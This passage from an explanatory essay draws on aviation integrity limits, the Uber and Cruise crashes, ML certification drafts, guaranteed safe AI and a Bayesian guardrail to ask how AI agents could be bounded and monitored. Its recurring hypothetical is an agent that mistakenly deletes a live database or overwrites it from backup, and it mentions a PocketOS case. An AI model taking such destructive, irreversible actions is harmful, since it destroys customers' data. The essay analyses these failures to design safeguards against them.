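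The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19 m/s. At a firm deceleration of 7 m/s², it had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. With the one-second delay, the software had to recognise the emergency about 2.4 seconds before impact. It detected an object 3.2 seconds before that deadline but didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds after it.

The changing labels were evidence that the software had not reliably identified what was ahead, and a monitor could have counted the changes without knowing the correct label. Slowing down after the second or third change might have prevented the crash. However, labels may also change often in harmless situations, so the false-alarm rate of such a rule would need measuring.

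The fallback was a human operator. The NTSB found that she looked back at the road about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The car's own automatic braking system was disabled, Fortune (2018) reported. By the time the software detected the emergency, even an immediate warning would have left the operator barely a second to understand it and brake.

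### The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it moved about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

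In a recall report to the federal road safety regulator that November, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore directed the car to pull out of traffic rather than stay where it was.

Pulling over was meant to be the safe response after a crash, but it was safe only if the software was right about what the car had hit. Staying still carried some risk from other traffic, but the car would not have dragged anyone. Because the car had already stopped, a person could have looked at the camera images before it moved again.

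Recovery actions on a company's computers can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a database is damaged and restores yesterday's backup over it. This would erase today's orders. It would be safer to restore the backup to a separate location and leave the original untouched until someone had compared the two.

### Runtime monitors since 2025

Some recent studies of robots compare failure detectors on how early they give a warning as well as on accuracy. One is *SAFE* (2025), in which Qiao Gu and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of models that control robots, to predict during a task whether the robot would fail. They set its alarm threshold with conformal prediction. A robot can often stop before it drops a cup, so a warning a few seconds early may be enough.

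For vehicles, Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, describe a monitor for a car with two ways of finding its position. One is a satellite receiver, and the other uses neural networks to track the car's movement from camera images. The monitor, called a safety cage, blocks either source if it breaks a fixed rule:

| Sign of trouble | Time in the rule | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
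|---|---|---|
| A camera keeps sending the same image | 2 s | 28 m |
| The satellite protection level is too large for the width of the road | 3 s | 42 m |
| A camera doesn't respond | 10 s | 139 m |

The safety cage also reduces the weight of a source whose quality is falling, for example when the networks find far fewer visual features than in the previous few images. This gives some protection before a rule blocks the source altogether.

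The researchers tested the safety cage in 360 simulated journeys, each with one deliberate fault in the satellite receiver or the cameras. The root-mean-square position error per journey, which gives large errors extra influence, averaged 8.5 m with the safety cage and 23.4 m when the two sources had fixed weights. It averaged 62.7 m with the receiver alone and 68.3 m with the cameras alone.

The safety cage did worse than fixed weights when each was judged by its worst journey, with a median position error of 75 m compared with 23 m. Gomez and colleagues also tuned its settings on some of the test scenarios, so the results may be better than they would be on new roads.

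The paper reports position errors but not how long the safety cage took to detect each fault, so we can't tell whether it would meet a time-to-alert limit. If both sources fail, the safety cage sends a critical alarm to the car's controller. The car then needs a way to stop safely without a trustworthy position.

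## How much risk could be allowed, and who would vouch for the figure?

Even a monitor that always meets its deadline will sometimes miss a false belief, so someone has to decide how often that is acceptable. In aviation, the limit depends on how bad the outcome would be, not on what the equipment can achieve.

### From severity to probability

Aircraft designers list the ways a system could fail and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. The FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set a maximum average probability for each class in their guidance for large aeroplanes (AC 25.1309 and AMC 25.1309). Each class also corresponds to a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system.

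| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

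The strictest figure came from the accident record. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which limited each condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

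Neither of these starting points is available for an agent that deletes databases. The natural baseline would be how often human engineers delete live databases by mistake, but companies have little reason to publish that rate. Nobody has a defensible count of the ways a deletion could go wrong.

Engineers divide the permitted risk further, among the causes of each failure. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup's total for vertical guidance is 1 in 10 million. In its 2015 simulations of GPS used alone, it assumed a 1 in 100 million probability of a constellation-wide fault, so that this cause would take up only a tenth of the total. The GPS operator had not yet committed to so low a figure, but has since.

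False alarms are also limited. *Advanced RAIM* explains that the probability of an interruption to LPV-200 service, from all causes together, may be at most 8 in a million per 15 seconds. Designers allotted half of this to the algorithm in the aircraft, which gives the 4 in a million used in the example with four instruments.

Software mistakes get no share of these budgets. A program doesn't wear out at random like a pump, and DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, doesn't assign it a failure rate. Instead, the severity class determines how much evidence engineers must produce about how they wrote and tested the program. This avoids the testing problem that Butler and Finelli identified, but it also means nobody in aviation vouches for a probability that the software is wrong.

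### Why the unit matters

A risk of 1 in 10 million means little without the period or operation it covers. The LPV-200 integrity limit applies to a whole aircraft approach, while the continuity limit applies to any 15 seconds of it. That continuity limit, 8 in a million per 15 seconds, adds up to about 80 in a million over a 150-second approach.

Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day. If every flight ended in an approach with exactly the risk that LPV-200 permits, hazardously misleading information would occur about once every 50 days. Now suppose that agents around the world take a billion actions a day, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million:

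1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 failures a day

For the agents to fail only once every 50 days, the limit on risk would have to be 2 in 100 billion per action, which is 5,000 times stricter than 1 in 10 million.

High volume also produces evidence quickly. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million actions without a failure, which agents taking a billion actions a day would complete in 43 minutes. The stricter figure would take 150 days. These trials would be live use, so any failures would affect real customers, and someone would have to find out whether each action was a mistake. A developer that replaces its model every three months would never run one model for 150 days. Most of the actions would also be harmless, such as reading a file, and their success is no evidence about deletions.

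The figure also depends on what counts as an operation. Suppose a storage cleanup takes 200 tool calls, one of which deletes a database. A limit of 1 in 10 million per call allows a risk of 1 in 50,000 per cleanup. If the developer splits the same work into 2,000 smaller calls, the limit allows 1 in 5,000. A limit per task removes this loophole but allows the same risk for changing one file as for migrating a whole company's data. A limit per irreversible command suits the deletion best, but it would miss harm that builds up through reversible steps, such as hundreds of small price changes that nobody notices for a quarter.

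An approach is a convenient unit because it has a clear start and end and much the same hazards each time. A general agent's work has no such unit, so it may be better to start with the total harm, as the aviation authorities did. For example, a developer might accept one mistaken deletion of live data a year across all its customers. If its agents delete 10,000 databases a day, the chance that any one deletion is a mistake can be at most 1 in 3.65 million. If use grows tenfold, that limit must become ten times stricter.

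### Failures that arrive together

An average of 100 failures a day could mean about 100 every day, or none for years and then a disaster. Copies of one agent share the same network and receive the same updates, so there is a real possibility that they would fail together.

Suppose a flawed update is in use on one day in 1,000 and makes 1 in 10,000 of that day's actions harmful, and nothing goes wrong on other days. The average risk is still only 1 in 10 million per action, but at a billion actions a day, the bad day brings 100,000 harmful actions. A cloud provider that can help 100 customers a day restore their data could not handle that many.

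A clean record is also much weaker evidence in this case. If failures were independent, the first day would almost certainly reveal the problem. If they come from a flawed update, there is a 69% chance that a whole year passes without a failure. Applying the 3/*n* rule to that year's 365 billion actions would then suggest that the risk was below about 1 in 120 billion, which is more than 10,000 times too low. The year contained only 365 relevant trials, because what matters is whether a flawed update was in use each day.

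Aviation applies the limit to each approach, even at the worst time, which would rule out this pattern. On the bad day the risk is 1 in 10,000 per action, a thousand times the limit, so the service would have to be unavailable, and someone would have to recognise the bad day in advance. A more practical precaution is to give each update to 1% of the agents first. The flawed update would then cause about 1,000 failures on its first day, which should be enough for the developer to notice and withdraw it.

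### Aviation's rules for machine learning

In late 2026, aviation's rules for machine learning are mostly drafts. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two main regulators. EASA is writing general rules before it approves applications, while the FAA is learning from individual projects and expects general standards to follow. Its three writers work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a single set of rules.

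EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it responds to EASA's duties under the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

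In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of binding rules. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with the responsible person remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters, the draft covers large language models but says regulators cannot currently certify artificial general intelligence. It would also let a system that clearly makes flying safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

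The two regulators may eventually share a technical standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Designers may not use the draft for anything above level C. It does not cover information security, so it does not address attackers. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026.

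| Rules | State in late 2026 | Uses covered | Numerical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposals | Draft | Systems that assist or work with people; levels A and B excluded at first | "Quantifiable" bounds on generalisation |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Models trained in advance on labelled data, levels C and D | Performance thresholds and accepted errors |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Published strategy, applied case by case | Models that no longer learn, starting with less critical uses | Expected error and level of confidence |

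Misleading vertical guidance on an LPV-200 approach is hazardous, which corresponds to level B. The draft standard therefore could not support a neural network that provided this guidance. The Daedalean team rated undetected wrong guidance as "major" when a pilot is looking out in daylight, so the standard might support its landing system in those conditions, but not for a fully autonomous landing.

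The FAA's best-known early case is much less ambitious. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it, and the function is classified as level D. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers should be able to compare the two on any number of inputs. There is no such reference algorithm for deciding whether a company still needs a database.

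### Does any regulator accept an error bound from a network?

Regulators ask for numbers partly because older software tests do not work on neural networks. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests run every part of the code. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input can exercise every neuron in a network, so testers learn almost nothing from complete coverage.

EASA's objective LM-04 asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new cases than on those already examined. For example, suppose engineers test a finished network on 10,000 independent images from the conditions in which it will operate. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most the observed rate plus:

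√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.012

The true rate is therefore at most 1.2 percentage points higher. With no observed failures, the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter limit of 0.03%, which is still 3,000 times as large as a risk of 1 in 10 million.

The evidence the FAA wants includes the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and a "level of confidence", which is a statistical assessment of how good the model's output is. The level of confidence comes closest to a protection level, but Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no required probability or alert limit for it. The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how engineers develop a model rather than on how well the finished model performs.

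None of these rules allows a number from a learned component to be used as a protection level. The bounds they call for describe performance over a whole range of conditions and support a decision to approve the system, whereas a protection level bounds the current error and is used to decide whether the crew may continue.

Regulators can also avoid certifying the learned component. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation authorities suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly favours guarding AI components with simpler systems that engineers can understand and check. Anyone designing such a guard for a general agent would have to specify what it should check.

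### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect the world. For the database, it would cover the company's services, its backups and the effects of the delete command.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the probability of permanently losing customers' data stays below 1 in 10 million.
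- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

This world model is separate from the one inside the agent, and people should be able to read and criticise it. The strongest certificate is a formal proof, but a proven upper limit on a probability would also count. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so even the system that finds the proof need not be trustworthy. The agent can be as opaque as a large neural network. Only the world model, the specification and the small program that checks the proof have to be right.

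The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this idea in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. ARIA originally planned to develop mathematical tools for writing world models, build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use them, and test the result in areas such as electricity grids. By late 2025, it had shifted its funding away from a specialised AI system and towards a broader set of mathematical tools, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. At the start of 2026, the programme was therefore closer to providing tools for a safety case than to certifying an agent.

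### A Bayesian bound on harm

Several descriptions of the world may fit the data used to build that scheme's world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, describes a method that considers many theories at once and bounds the probability of harm under the true one without knowing which it is.

Each theory starts with a weight, its prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The core result is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds at every time *t*:

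*w*ₜ(true theory) ≥ *δ* × *w*₀(true theory)

Here *w*₀ is a theory's weight at the start, *w*ₜ is its weight at time *t*, and *δ* is a small probability that the designer chooses. Bad luck can make the true theory look unlikely, but rarely extremely unlikely. This follows from the same theorem by Ville that limits false alarms in a test martingale. If the data come from the true theory, 1/*w*ₜ behaves like the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*.

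A guardrail can therefore discard every theory whose weight has fallen below *δ* × *w*₀(true theory) and take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. The true theory is almost certainly among those remaining, so its probability of harm is almost certainly no higher than this maximum. The agent may act only if the maximum is below the limit.

Suppose there are three theories about the database: nobody uses it (prior 90%), a quarterly report reads it (9%), or customers use it daily (1%). The log shows no reads for thirty days. That is certain under the first theory, has a probability of about two-thirds under the second, and is practically impossible under the third. The theories' probabilities become about 94%, 6% and zero. Averaging over the theories would put the risk of harm from deletion at 6%, but the guardrail puts it at 100%, because deletion would certainly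 be harmful under the second theory, which is still plausible.

More evidence can change this. If *δ* is 0.1% and the true theory's prior is at least 1%, the cutoff is 0.001%. The agent checks for services connected to the database, using a query that misses 1 live database in 100. If it finds none, the second theory's weight falls to about 0.07%. Another independent query with the same result lowers it to 0.0007%, which is below the cutoff, so the guardrail permits the deletion. The chance that the guardrail has wrongly discarded the true theory is at most 0.1%, below the 0.24% at which deletion stops being worthwhile.

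For a *δ* of 1 in 10 million, four independent queries would be enough, rather than 30 million test deletions, but only because of what the theories assume. Suppose the designer adds a fourth theory, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, in which the quarterly report exists and every query reads the same outdated inventory. If the first query gives a wrong answer, the other three repeat it and provide no further evidence. This theory therefore keeps a weight of roughly 1 in 100,000, which is above *δ*, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the designer never thinks of this theory, the guardrail permits the deletion.

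The result has demanding conditions. The true theory must be on the list, and the designer must know a lower limit for its prior. The weights must follow Bayes' rule exactly, and each theory must give a definite probability of harm. The data do not have to be independent, however, which makes the result more suitable for an agent than ordinary conformal prediction. (The paper has another version for independent data, in which a cautious estimate eventually bounds the true risk, but it does not say after how many observations.)

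Bengio and colleagues tried such guardrails on a toy gambling problem in which some choices cause an explosion. The problem was small enough for a computer to calculate the weights exactly, but a realistic set of theories would be far too large for that. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, aims to train a neural network to approximate the calculation and serve as a guardrail for other systems. The approximation would have its own errors, and nobody has a protection level for them. Neither this work nor guaranteed safe AI appears to have produced a bound on harm for a general-purpose agent in ordinary use.

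### A proof about a model

Both proposals face the objection that a proof about a model does not show that the model fits the world. Andrew Dickson raises it in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof shows what follows from a set of symbols, whereas safety depends on physical systems and people that no one can describe completely. If the world model places the backups on a separate volume when they are on the same one, as in the PocketOS case, a valid proof could certify a disastrous deletion as safe.

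Proponents accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, but reply that this is true of all engineering, since a bridge calculation also relies on a model of steel. They argue that a written model is easier to criticise than a neural network because specialists can inspect each assumption. The model can also include uncertainty by allowing a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, safer system when the two differ.

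The reply is convincing for systems that specialists already understand well, such as a power grid. It is weaker for a general agent, whose monitor would not detect the quarterly report in time. A range of possible behaviour is also wide enough only if someone has thought of what it should include. Still, the proof lets outsiders concentrate on checking the world model and the specification instead of the whole agent.

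### Independent evidence

In satellite navigation, the people who vouch for a figure are largely separate from those who benefit from it. The operator commits to a fault rate, and the aviation authorities use their own receivers to check whether the operator meets it, then decide which figures aircraft may use. The signals are public, so anyone with a receiver at a surveyed point can also measure the errors.

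A good figure can be unusable until someone vouches for it. In 2015, the WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup found that GPS ranges were accurate to about a metre or better, but the satellites broadcast an accuracy figure of at least 2.4 m, which was too large for Advanced RAIM to support LPV-200. The subgroup expected that operators might hesitate to promise the accuracy they were already achieving until their satellites had a long enough record. It also considered letting the authorities replace the operators' orbit and clock data with their own every hour. This would have reduced reliance on the operators' promises, but aircraft would have needed a new message within the hour before an approach.

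AI developers hold most of the corresponding evidence themselves, including the model, the training data and the logs.

| Evidence | Who supplies it in aviation | Who could supply it for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Promised failure rate | Satellite operators | Developers, in contracts with penalties |
| Measured errors | Aviation authorities and universities | Cloud providers and customers |
| Approved fault priors | Aviation authorities | A regulator with access to the logs |
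| Causes of accidents | Public investigators | Investigators who can demand the model and its records |

Private certifiers could provide expertise. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), published by the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria, addresses how to certify AI in safety-critical uses. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also gives outside assessors an important role in building confidence in AI. But if the developer pays the assessor and decides what the assessor may see, the assessor is less independent than an authority with its own receivers. An assessor who reviews the logs with a language model may also make the same mistakes as the agent. EASA advises aviation authorities to settle early what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may require an independent assessment.

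Cloud providers are perhaps the closest equivalent to the aviation authorities' receivers. They record which databases agents delete, and they hear from customers who want their data back. If several providers pooled records of 10,000 deletions a day and found no mistakes in a year, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that the risk is below about 1 in 1.2 million per deletion. The pool would provide 730 times as much evidence as a single company could gather in a year from 1,250 deletions a quarter. This assumes that failures are independent, that the agents stay the same, and that customers notice and report every loss.
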